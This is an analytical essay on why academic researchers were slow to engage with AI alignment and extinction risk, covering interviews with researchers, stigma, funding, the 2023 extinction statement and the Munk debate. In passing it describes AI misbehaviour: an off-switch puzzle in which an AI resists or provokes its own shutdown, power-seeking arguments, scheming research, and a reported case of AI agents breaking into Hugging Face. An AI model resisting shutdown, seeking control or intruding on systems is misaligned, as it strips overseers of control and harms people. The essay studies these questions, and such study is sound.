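Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in Tübingen when he published his account in October 2022. By then he had talked about AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, depending on what counts as a conversation, and most were doctoral students. He met some at two events for young European researchers, where he and a colleague stood next to a poster inviting questions. He reports his impressions of these conversations without tallying the responses.

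People were less likely to take him seriously if he opened with existential risk. They suspected that he wanted attention, or that he was using an enormous harm to make a tiny probability seem important, known as Pascal's mugging. They were more interested when he opened with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what a neural network is doing. He decided not to mention extinction unless somebody asked.

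This is useful evidence because the same person presented much the same concern in two ways, but he did not choose his opening at random. Over the years he had these conversations, he also became more senior and, he thought, perhaps better at the pitch. If he mostly used the extinction opening early on, which seems likely, some of the difference was due to inexperience.

Hobbhahn's own explanation for the reaction is that his listeners had never heard a detailed account of how AI could drive civilisation to extinction. He says he would doubt the same claim about nuclear power plants or too much fertiliser, because he cannot think of a detailed way for either to do it. If he is right, his listeners reacted badly to a huge claim because it came without a mechanism, and they would have treated the fertiliser claim in the same way. This explanation also has little to do with science fiction or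 effective altruism.

Postdocs and professors seemed the most dismissive, although he had spoken to only a handful of professors and some of them were intrigued. He suggests that their status depended on their existing field, that they had less reason to defer to a student, and that they had seen many promises about AI go unfulfilled. The last is a fairly good reason for doubt.

The doctoral students worried about their careers and feared they would not be able to publish. They knew that the academic safety community was small and that others often saw it as "not serious" or "too abstract". Many asked how they could contribute, but they were often keener to describe their current topic as safety than to change it. Even those who agreed that the problem was very large rarely did anything differently. Their fear doesn't show what happened to students who took the risk, but it could have kept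 these students out of the field even if it was unjustified.

He also wrote that whether academics saw AI safety as reasonable or as "alarmist, sci-fi, billionaire-driven BS" mattered more than he had expected, because they review papers and make funding decisions. That phrase combines two of the associations, and he wrote it a month before FTX collapsed. Yet he found that most people were more open than he had expected and that the conversations had become much easier over about three years.

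### Gates's interviews

Gates was more systematic. In February and March 2022 they interviewed 97 researchers, 92 of whom they had found through the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. Gates explained in a talk that June that the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, so that people who already cared about the subject would not be more likely to accept. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates asked when AI might be able to do a chief executive's job and then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, which is also dangerous.

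| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Had heard of AI safety | 76% |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 41% |
| Said at some point that such AI would eventually exist | 75% |
| Called the first argument valid at some point | 55 of 95 who responded |
| Might be interested in working on alignment | 13 of 55 who responded |
| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs 5–6 months later | 42 of 82 (51%) |
| Reported a new action at work 5–6 months later | 12 of 82 (15%) |

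More than half of these researchers had never heard of alignment in early 2022, so they could not have been avoiding it because of its associations. When Gates raised the idea, thirty of them called the first argument valid, which suggests that they did not find it absurd. Many researchers, then, had not engaged with alignment because they had not heard of it. Publication on forums could partly explain why they had not, but disdain for effective altruism could not, at least not directly.

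Those who disagreed generally gave reasons. Some expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to test systems before releasing them. Others said that nobody would give an AI such a badly designed objective, or that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another either. Gates found several of these replies weak and said so during the interviews, but they addressed the argument rather than the people who make it.

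The interviews also give some reason to doubt Hobbhahn's impression of senior researchers. People who accepted Gates's arguments had notably higher h-indices than those who rejected them, and academics were slightly more likely than industry researchers to accept both arguments. But only three of the 97 interviewees were full professors, so neither Hobbhahn nor Gates can tell us much about the field's most senior researchers.

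These figures are rough. One person did most of the transcript coding, without blinding, and Gates did not check all of it. Researchers counted as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point in the interview, even if they rejected it at another. Gates also tended not to ask unconvinced researchers whether they would work on alignment, so the share of the whole sample interested in doing so was probably lower than 13 out of 55.

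The 51% figure should be read cautiously. These researchers had spent up to an hour with an interviewer who argued back, and the same project later emailed them to ask whether the conversation had affected them, so some may have said yes to be polite. Doing something new, which 15% reported, is a more demanding measure, but the people who reported it were not those who had expressed interest in alignment research. Of the 13 who had said they might work on alignment, 11 answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. All 12 who did report one had either said no to alignment research or not answered the question. Gates and Collin Burns later tested introductory readings on researchers, but the interviews do not show whether a different introduction would have led more people to act.

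### Witnesses who wanted the field to grow

Two safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, wrote in 2022 that "safety" and "value alignment" were generally toxic words in machine learning, and that people often derided talk of superintelligence as "not serious", "not grounded" or "science fiction". In their view, "safety" was becoming more acceptable because researchers linked it with respectable subjects such as robustness.

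A reader objected that a 2016 survey of AI researchers seemed to show more sympathy. The reply was that the remark rested mainly on Hendrycks's experience in the field, and that surveys do not always reveal how people feel about a research area or those who work in it. This may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to check. The reply also mentioned that over 60% of the researchers surveyed saw the problem as a low present concern, but that may reflect a view about timing, like Ng's, rather than contempt.

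Hobbhahn, Gates, Hendrycks, Woodside and Krueger all wanted more academics to work on catastrophic risk. People who have faced ridicule may remember it better than their many uneventful conversations, but academics may also have been more polite to these five in person than when talking among themselves. Hobbhahn's finding is more convincing because people were friendlier than he expected. Saphra is the closest to an outside observer, but her published remark is a single comparison.

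### Other reasons for slow uptake

Many researchers thought the danger was far away. Of Gates's interviewees who expected highly capable AI at some point, 40% put it 50 to 200 years off and 32% within 50 years. Those who expected it later were less interested in working on alignment, and the few already working on alignment all expected such AI within 50 years. Someone who thinks it is a century away has little reason to give up a topic that gets them published. Gates had some sympathy with this, conceding that people who worried about AI in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress without knowing about deep learning. Gates interviewed the researchers in private, so they had less reason to exaggerate how distant AI was for fear of sounding foolish, though some could conceivably have done so.

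No system clearly had the problem, either. Burden et al. describe the work before 2014 as largely theoretical, and they credit deep learning with showing what advanced AI might look like and so making experiments possible. Their example is an AI with an off switch, which Soares and colleagues analysed. The AI assigns a value *s* to being switched off and expects a value *c* from carrying on.

- If *s* is lower than *c*, the AI has a reason to stop people pressing the switch.
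- If *s* is higher than *c*, it has a reason to make people press it, perhaps by behaving badly.
- If its designers make it indifferent between the two, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent.

This is a good puzzle, and it shows that early work could be rigorous. But researchers had no AI capable enough to plan around its off switch, so they could not measure how serious the problem was or test whether a proposed solution worked. A reviewer at a machine-learning conference could have rejected the paper for that reason without having heard of LessWrong. Some of Gates's interviewees gave a similar reason for not working on alignment, saying they would need to see examples in current systems first.

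A topic without experiments usually has no benchmark either. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that machine learning advances by setting measurable goals, and that researchers distrust measures that depend heavily on human judgment. The safety research the field later published fits this explanation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 93.8% relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of papers on AI ethics. The largest group of safety papers, 34.9%, was on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 19.3% were on red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave.

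Machine-learning and language-processing conferences published 97.1% of these safety papers, so they were willing to accept research under that name. But the count covers only conference papers, so it cannot show how much work stayed on forums, and a paper on interpretability need not concern catastrophe. Some authors may also have chosen measurable topics partly to avoid ridicule for discussing extinction, and a preference for numbers would have led them to the same topics.

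Publication depends partly on chance, even for papers on established topics. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same tenth of the submissions. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected from random decisions. A student who needs several papers to get a job has good reason to avoid a slow new topic that few reviewers understand, even if every reviewer is fair. The same randomness makes a small bias hard to detect, because an author whose safety paper is rejected cannot tell whether the reviewer disliked the topic or the rejection was bad luck.

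### A community with its own institutions

Many safety researchers did not try very hard to reach academics. In a 2023 post cited by Transformer, Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine-learning conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were all too busy and nobody wanted to. Hostile reviewers were not among the reasons. Some researchers also thought there wasn't time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel they "can't be standing around writing". Hobbhahn had advised people in 2022 to send academics papers, but even he complained, once he was running Apollo Research, another safety non-profit, that the fastest conferences take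 about three months.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of this community in 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as an ethnography. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre where Ahmed had worked with some of her co-authors, lists the study's four settings: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The researchers argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer-science student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, gets a job at a technology company because of what the club discussed, and keeps up with safety research through the forums. This student does not need an academic supervisor who works on the subject.

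Ahmed and colleagues found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and saw a danger that its members would all come to think alike. Transformer makes the same criticism with more recent examples. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations with ties to effective altruism. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

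The essay also cites a 2025 paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. The paper warns that a small, tight-knit group of researchers who already worry about rogue AI may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour. It takes the risk seriously and calls for better experiments. An academic who shares this concern about over-interpretation might keep a distance from the community on methodological grounds.

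Insularity and stigma are hard to separate because each could have caused the other. Mockery from academics gave people a reason to build their own forums and institutes, which left academics with fewer chances to find out that the mockery was unfair. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community, not the academics who ignored it, so we cannot tell from their fieldwork which came first. Researchers in language processing complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability often reinvented existing methods because they did not engage with mainstream conferences. Hobbhahn, from the AI safety side, had noticed something similar when academics pointed him to a large literature on robustness and interpretability that he had not known about.

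Companies also kept some of the research out of the literature. From around 2022, firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about what their staff could publish, and a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes a broader claim from Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that examined the culture of AI safety. They argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what can be said in mainstream computer-science publications. If so, the pressure would affect any research that was awkward for AI companies, whoever wrote it.

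### Money and students

Effective altruism also paid for academic work that might not have existed without it. At the end of the June 2022 talk, Gates told students and faculty that they could get money for alignment research from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, all of which had ties to effective altruism. According to Transformer, US federal agencies had little interest in the subject, and Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million on advanced AI since January 2024, including grants to universities and individual researchers.

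Donors close to effective altruism also funded training. They provide much of the funding for MATS, a programme that pairs people early in their careers with experienced alignment researchers. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Saphra said that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in universities and that academics had no shortage of students who wanted to work on it. In a 2024 paper with Sarah Wiegreffe, she joked that language researchers were moving into interpretability because students needed advisors, funders needed grant recipients and there was free pizza.

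Each academic who took up the subject also made it easier to defend. Hobbhahn could reassure nervous doctoral students by pointing to Hendrycks, Krueger, Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman, who had made the academic safety community much bigger. Publicity probably helped too. Burden et al. suggest that the attention *Superintelligence* received may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. The book had annoyed Krueger's colleagues in Montréal, but it may also have brought in the people who later made the subject respectable.

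The funders' preferences had drawbacks. Hendrycks called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and on grantmakers. Researchers who took the funders' money also became associated with them. But few others were offering money, and a student who would otherwise have had to choose another topic was better off with the grant, despite the awkward association.

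### The size of the delay

Any estimate of the delay depends on what we imagine happening instead. If effective altruism and the rationalist community had never existed, academics would have had less to be suspicious of, but they would also have had far less money and fewer trained students, and fewer people would have been making the argument. Academic work on alignment would probably have started later. If the same money and arguments had come from people whom machine-learning researchers already respected, there would have been less stigma by association, and the work would probably have started somewhat earlier.

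The associations cannot have held back much experimental work before about 2012, because there was little to experiment on. They could have done the most harm between roughly 2015 and 2022, when capable systems and grants were available but talk of extinction could still embarrass a student. Even then, some academics worked on topics described as safety. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 15% of researchers said they were "very familiar" with AI safety, which the questionnaire explained as having worked on it. The survey used a broad definition of AI safety, so much of that work may have been on ordinary reliability. Any delay would mainly have affected research into loss of control.

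Early losses of researchers could also have compounded. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that if more people had focused on safety in 2009, many more professors would have been working on it in 2022, and those professors would have trained more students. A few people put off in 2015 could therefore have a disproportionate effect, though no one has counted how many there were.

This evidence is consistent with a delay of a few months, or of a year or two, in academic work on loss of control. It is much harder to believe that stigma alone kept academics away for a decade. When Gates put the first argument to researchers in private, more than half accepted it at some point, yet few changed anything at work. Hobbhahn's students likewise often agreed that the problem was serious but did not switch to working on it. They needed publications and citations, and most of their research was far from alignment,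 so they would have had much the same reasons to avoid any new topic with few journals, jobs or supervisors.

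## What did the 2023 extinction statement change?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks runs, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio, who had both recently become much more worried. Neither LeCun nor any leader of his employer, Meta, had signed.

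The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts share them. Krueger, who initiated the statement, was blunter when he testified to Canadian parliamentarians. He said, without giving examples, that extinction was a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it.

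Hendrycks kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about the details could still sign it. He told the New York Times that listing thirty policies would have diluted the message, and he told Fortune that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). But because the statement is so short, readers can infer little about what each signatory believes. Someone who thought extinction had a one in a thousand chance could sign alongside someone who thought it likely. The security researcher Bruce Schneier signed, then explained on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not the word "extinction".

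Many of the signatories were academics. Of the first fifty names, 21 are professors, and the Center for AI Safety classes 15 of those as AI scientists. Professors also make up much of the rest of the list, though many work in physics, philosophy or medicine. Yudkowsky and the staff of Open Philanthropy appear hundreds of names below Hinton. The organisers may have just put famous people first, but the order meant that a reader suspicious of LessWrong would see Turing Award winners before anyone from the forum.

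Horvitz and Selman, who reported in 2009 that AAAI's panel doubted people would lose control of AI, both signed the statement. Kurzweil and his old critic Rees also signed it.

### The pause letter

Ten weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a much longer letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output and legal liability for harm. The letter mentions propaganda, job losses and loss of control, but not extinction. Its references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper co-written by Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, two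 of the best-known critics of talk about extinction.

The pause letter eventually had 31,810 signatures, but few came from the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The May statement was no more nuanced, but it did not call for a pause. Meyer suspected that executives liked it in large part because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do.

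### How a list of names can weaken a stigma

Suppose ten researchers are privately worried about extinction, and each will say so only after enough other people have. The first needs to see two people speak, the second needs three, and so on up to eleven for the tenth. Nobody speaks, and each of the ten infers from the silence that the others are not worried. Then two professors elsewhere sign a public statement. The first researcher now speaks, which makes three speakers, so the second does too, and the chain continues until all ten have spoken, although none of them has changed their mind about AI.

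If the third researcher needs five people to speak first instead of four, the chain stops at four speakers and eight of the ten researchers stay silent. Two fields with almost the same private opinions could therefore react very differently to the same statement.

A joint statement has an advantage over individual warnings because the organisers can collect signatures quietly and release them together, so nobody has to go first in public. According to Roose, the organisers initially showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then spread to the major AI companies, where some employees signed.

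The 2023 statement can also make researchers' concern about extinction common knowledge in a way that an anonymous survey cannot, so that everyone in the field knows about it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. A doctoral student can learn from a survey that many researchers are worried. From a widely reported list of names, she can also infer that her supervisor has probably seen it, so she can bring up extinction without first having to show that serious people worry about it.

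### What researchers believed and what they said

If this account is right, private opinion should have changed little while more people spoke in public. Surveys fit the first part, since the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at about 5% in both 2022 and late 2023. In public, signatories of the 2015 open letter had endorsed a vague reference to "potential pitfalls", whereas hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement, which used the word "extinction".

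Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. He said even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". But the famous signatories did not fit this description well. Altman had warned a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that the technology could "go quite wrong". Russell had been giving such warnings for a decade. Hinton had resigned from Google at the start of the month, and Meyer attributes his earlier reticence to his job there, which is a different obstacle from stigma.

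The account is more plausible for the less famous academic signatories, some of whom may never have mentioned extinction in public before. To find out, someone would have to ask them when they first became worried and whom they had told. Such a study is feasible, since Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories of the pause letter about their motives for *Why They're Worried*. Researchers who did not sign would also have to be asked how many of their colleagues they thought were worried, ideally before and after the statement. The surveys covered only respondents' own opinions, so they cannot show that anyone had felt alone.

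Gates's interviews are a reason to doubt that a large majority of researchers were secretly worried before the statement. Most of the researchers Gates interviewed had never heard of alignment, so they probably weren't hiding any fear about it. The statement's main effect on them may have been to make them aware of the subject.

Officials started to treat the subject more seriously. In spring 2023 a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI. Krueger (2023) recalled in *Facing ai extinction*, published in New Scientist that April, that she could not suppress her laughter. When reporters asked her about the May statement, she replied soberly that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. The second question was easier to take seriously because Hinton and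 Bengio had signed the statement. But President Biden had also met the heads of the leading AI companies earlier that month, so the White House had another reason to prepare a careful answer.

### ChatGPT and the crowded spring of 2023

The statement came six months after ChatGPT, eleven weeks after GPT-4 and four weeks after Hinton's resignation. Any comparison of 2022 with 2023 or 2024 therefore measures the combined effect of all four events. Public worry also predated the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future.

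Academic publishing makes the effect harder to see because papers take months to write and review. The NeurIPS 2023 deadline fell in mid-May, so none of that year's main conference papers could have been a response to the statement. By the next deadline, researchers had spent a year with much more capable systems and had many new failures to study.

The academic literature devoted to existential risk from AI was still small in September 2024. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic databases for articles mainly about the subject, and had 81 left after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. They did not compare the numbers before and after May 2023. They also excluded articles that mention the risk only briefly, which is how most machine-learning papers would mention it. Their count would therefore leave out a paper if the statement had only encouraged its author to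 add a sentence on extinction to the introduction.

An analyst could separate the causes better by comparing monthly counts of papers on extinction and on lost jobs. ChatGPT made people worry about both, whereas the statement concerned only extinction. If papers on both topics grew by 80% after the spring of 2023, the statement probably added little. If papers on extinction grew by 150% and papers on jobs by 80%, the difference would suggest a cause specific to extinction, though that could still be Hinton rather than the statement. Conference calls for papers would be especially informative because the organisers choose which topics to name, but nobody seems to have compared them this way.

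The clearest evidence of the statement's influence is in politics. In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI", which Bareis and colleagues point out was a literal echo of the statement. ChatGPT might have led her to talk about AI, but not to use those words.

Attention to warnings about AI has not risen steadily since the 2023 statement. Fortune (2026) compared three posts by researchers who had resigned from AI companies. Jan Leike's, in May 2024, had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, in February 2026, had roughly one million in its first 48 hours, and Jacob Coxon's, in September 2026, passed 100 million within days. If the statement had steadily widened the audience for such warnings, Sharma's post would probably have reached more people than Leike's.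 Coxon wrote after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, so his readers had a recent example of AI systems out of control. But view counts measure curiosity, and a post can spread because people find it ridiculous.

### The distraction objection

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main complaints. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for a supposedly all-powerful technology, which helps the companies that sell it. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, while people with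 other perspectives go unheard.

Bender had made a similar point on the day of the statement, saying that people should worry about the harm corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. She was attaching a science-fiction label to the signatories, but her argument about who is responsible for harm does not depend on that label.

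The philosopher Huw Price, who signed the statement, replied to *Nature* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk, and appealed to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction only because it is improbable. It does not show how to choose between the many disasters we can imagine, which is why Hobbhahn's listeners suspected him of Pascal's mugging. It also does not answer the complaint that attention is limited.

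Swoboda and colleagues tried to set out that complaint as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and leads executives to dominate policy debates, companies to frame the discussion around the future, and politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth, and it would also explain the growing fear. They also note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the May statement alongside the executives. That is a weaker reply, because a few executives can dominate a debate even when many others sign the same statement. One co-author works at the Future of Life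 Institute, which organised the pause letter.

Another reply is that the two kinds of risk are not separate. A year before the editorial, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For example, a country in which AI has damaged public debate might handle a nuclear crisis badly. If they are right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. But they describe their paper as a first step and do not estimate the size of the effect.

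Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction objection in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*. In three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, focused on its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

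The sample was large and the researchers had specified their tests in advance, so this is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a grant panel has a fixed budget and a legislature has a fixed number of days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

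California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Critics of the bill said that proposals like it steered American policy towards speculative threats. To show this, they would need to find measures against present harms that failed because legislators were busy with SB 1047.

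The statement's brevity made it easy to sign, but other critics found it too vague. A professor of AI wrote in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* that the statement's authors should explain how extinction could happen. He had met many of the signatories and considered them among the most reputable scientists in the field, so his request for more explanation is hard to attribute to stigma. Hobbhahn met the same objection when he mentioned extinction without describing a mechanism.

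### Later letters

The Future of Life Institute released another short statement in October 2025, this time with a demand. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

| Document | Demand | Signatures | Heads of leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 | Only Elon Musk |
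| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | More than 350 at launch | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 134,000 by 2026 | None at launch |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government support for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI | More than 1,100 at launch | Included Anthropic's |

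*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both the extinction statement and the 2025 superintelligence statement. The company heads signed only the first. Since they had already signed a statement about extinction, embarrassment about the subject can hardly explain why they didn't sign the second. They had a commercial reason to oppose the ban it proposed, and some may sincerely have thought the ban was bad policy.

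The 2026 letter is a better sign that insiders could speak openly. An employee who calls for a slowdown is asking their employer to slow work on the products it sells, and usually has less protection than a tenured professor. Signing was presumably less risky at Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed. A coordinated slowdown would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so a company that would not pause alone could still favour it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month, so, as in 2023, it is hard to separate the letter's effect from that of other events.

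By September 2026, some researchers at AI companies were giving odds of extinction under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without better alignment people would permanently lose control of superintelligence, and that most people could then die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neither case is good evidence that the 2023 statement made researchers more willing to speak, because both men had worked on the problem for years and had signed the statement. A professor with no ties to AI safety who began to discuss extinction in lectures or grant applications would be much better evidence, but the news rarely covers such cases.

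## Did it matter that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio voiced concern?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the work on neural networks that became deep learning. By Krueger's account, all three had played down the danger of runaway AI in the 2010s. In the spring of 2023 Hinton and Bengio said publicly that they had changed their minds, but LeCun still held his earlier view.

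### Hinton's reasons

Hinton was 75 when he resigned from Google. He told the New York Times, which broke the news on 1 May 2023, that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer did. On Twitter that day, he denied that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly. Swoboda and colleagues nonetheless write that he left mainly to be free to criticise Google.

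Hinton's shorter timeline came from comparing brains with neural networks, which both store what they learn in the strengths of their connections. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Hinton estimated that the largest language models had about a trillion, yet they held far more general knowledge than any one person. He concluded that their training method might be better than whatever the brain uses.

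Digital networks can also pool what they learn. Suppose a company runs 10,000 identical copies of a network, and each copy reads different documents and works out small changes to its connections. If the company averages the changes and applies them to every copy, each one has learned from all the documents. People have to pass on what they know by talking and writing, which is much slower.

Hinton also repeated Russell and Bostrom's argument that a system has a reason to seek control whatever its goals. His own additions were mostly about how capable the machines might become, where he had the most expertise. Even there, a sceptic could reply that a machine can hold more facts than a person without reasoning better.

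### Bengio's reasons

Bengio signed the pause letter and then explained his thinking in essays on his website. "How Rogue AIs May Arise", from May 2023, starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so it should be possible to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Bengio argues that a computer that learned as well as a person would soon overtake people, because it could have more memory and exchange information faster. If someone gave it badly chosen goals and the means to act on them, it might seek power to achieve them. A malicious person could also tell it to do harm. Even if most developers and users behaved well, one careless or malicious person would be enough for this to happen.

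In July 2024 Bengio answered his colleagues' objections one at a time, including the belief that human-level AI is centuries away and the complaint that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. His main point was that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what its developers intend. To those who called the argument a Pascal's wager, he replied that he did not think the probability of catastrophe was tiny.

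Bengio also tried to explain why he had taken so long. He had known the arguments for years, having debated them with Krueger in 2015 and later read Russell's *Human Compatible*, but he had assumed that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. After ChatGPT, he thought it might take five to twenty years. In an August 2023 essay on the psychology of AI researchers, he added that people want to believe their work is good for the world, and that this had made the arguments hard for him to take in.

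Neither Bengio's long timeline nor his pride in his work was a matter of stigma. The timeline was a reason, though a mistaken one, and his pride would have got in the way whoever had raised the alarm. But Krueger remembers Bengio blaming science fiction for the worry about AI. The association with science fiction may therefore have mattered more than Bengio's essays suggest, since people do not always remember accurately why they once ignored something.

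### The Munk debate

In June 2023, at a public Munk Debate in Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute professor who studies intelligence in people and machines, argued against it. About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand and slightly fewer did afterwards, but this is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought.

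| Point in dispute | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun and Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| When machines might surpass people | Possibly within years or a couple of decades | Not soon, because current systems lack basic abilities |
| Whether they would have dangerous aims | A system with almost any goal may seek control to achieve it | The wish to dominate comes from evolution, and a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant |
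| Whether people can make them safe in time | Nobody knows how, and one bad actor may be enough | Engineers will improve safety step by step, as they did with aircraft |

LeCun's point about evolution works better against the films than against Bengio, whose argument does not depend on machines wanting to rule. LeCun replies that developers will build limits into the machines' objectives. They therefore disagree mainly about whether developers can do this reliably, which a debate cannot settle.

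Mitchell still held her view in April 2024. In an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. But a system could understand what people value without caring about it, as a confidence trickster understands his victims. Mitchell's argument works better against older stories in which a machine takes an instruction absurdly literally, because language models are fairly good at working out what people mean.

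Andrew Ng, who had compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars, found some support for his view in his own experiment. In late 2023 he gave GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war and told it to reduce carbon emissions, pointing out that people were the biggest cause. GPT-4 never used the function. This is reassuring about GPT-4, but Bengio was worried about much more capable systems that act for long periods without supervision.

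In June 2023 Ng asked people to explain to him how AI could cause extinction, and he discussed the question with Hinton in a recorded conversation. By that autumn he was accusing large technology companies of promoting the fear to win regulation that would hurt their competitors.

LeCun's position has hardly changed. He told the VivaTech conference that language models were useful and even superhuman at translation, but that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while machines with billions of hours of data still could not drive everywhere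 unaided (NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*).

In 2015, Ng also argued from the gap between how humans and machines learn, using translation as his example. That gap remains, but machines have still become superhuman translators, so it is a poor guide to what they will be unable to do.

### Standing and self-interest

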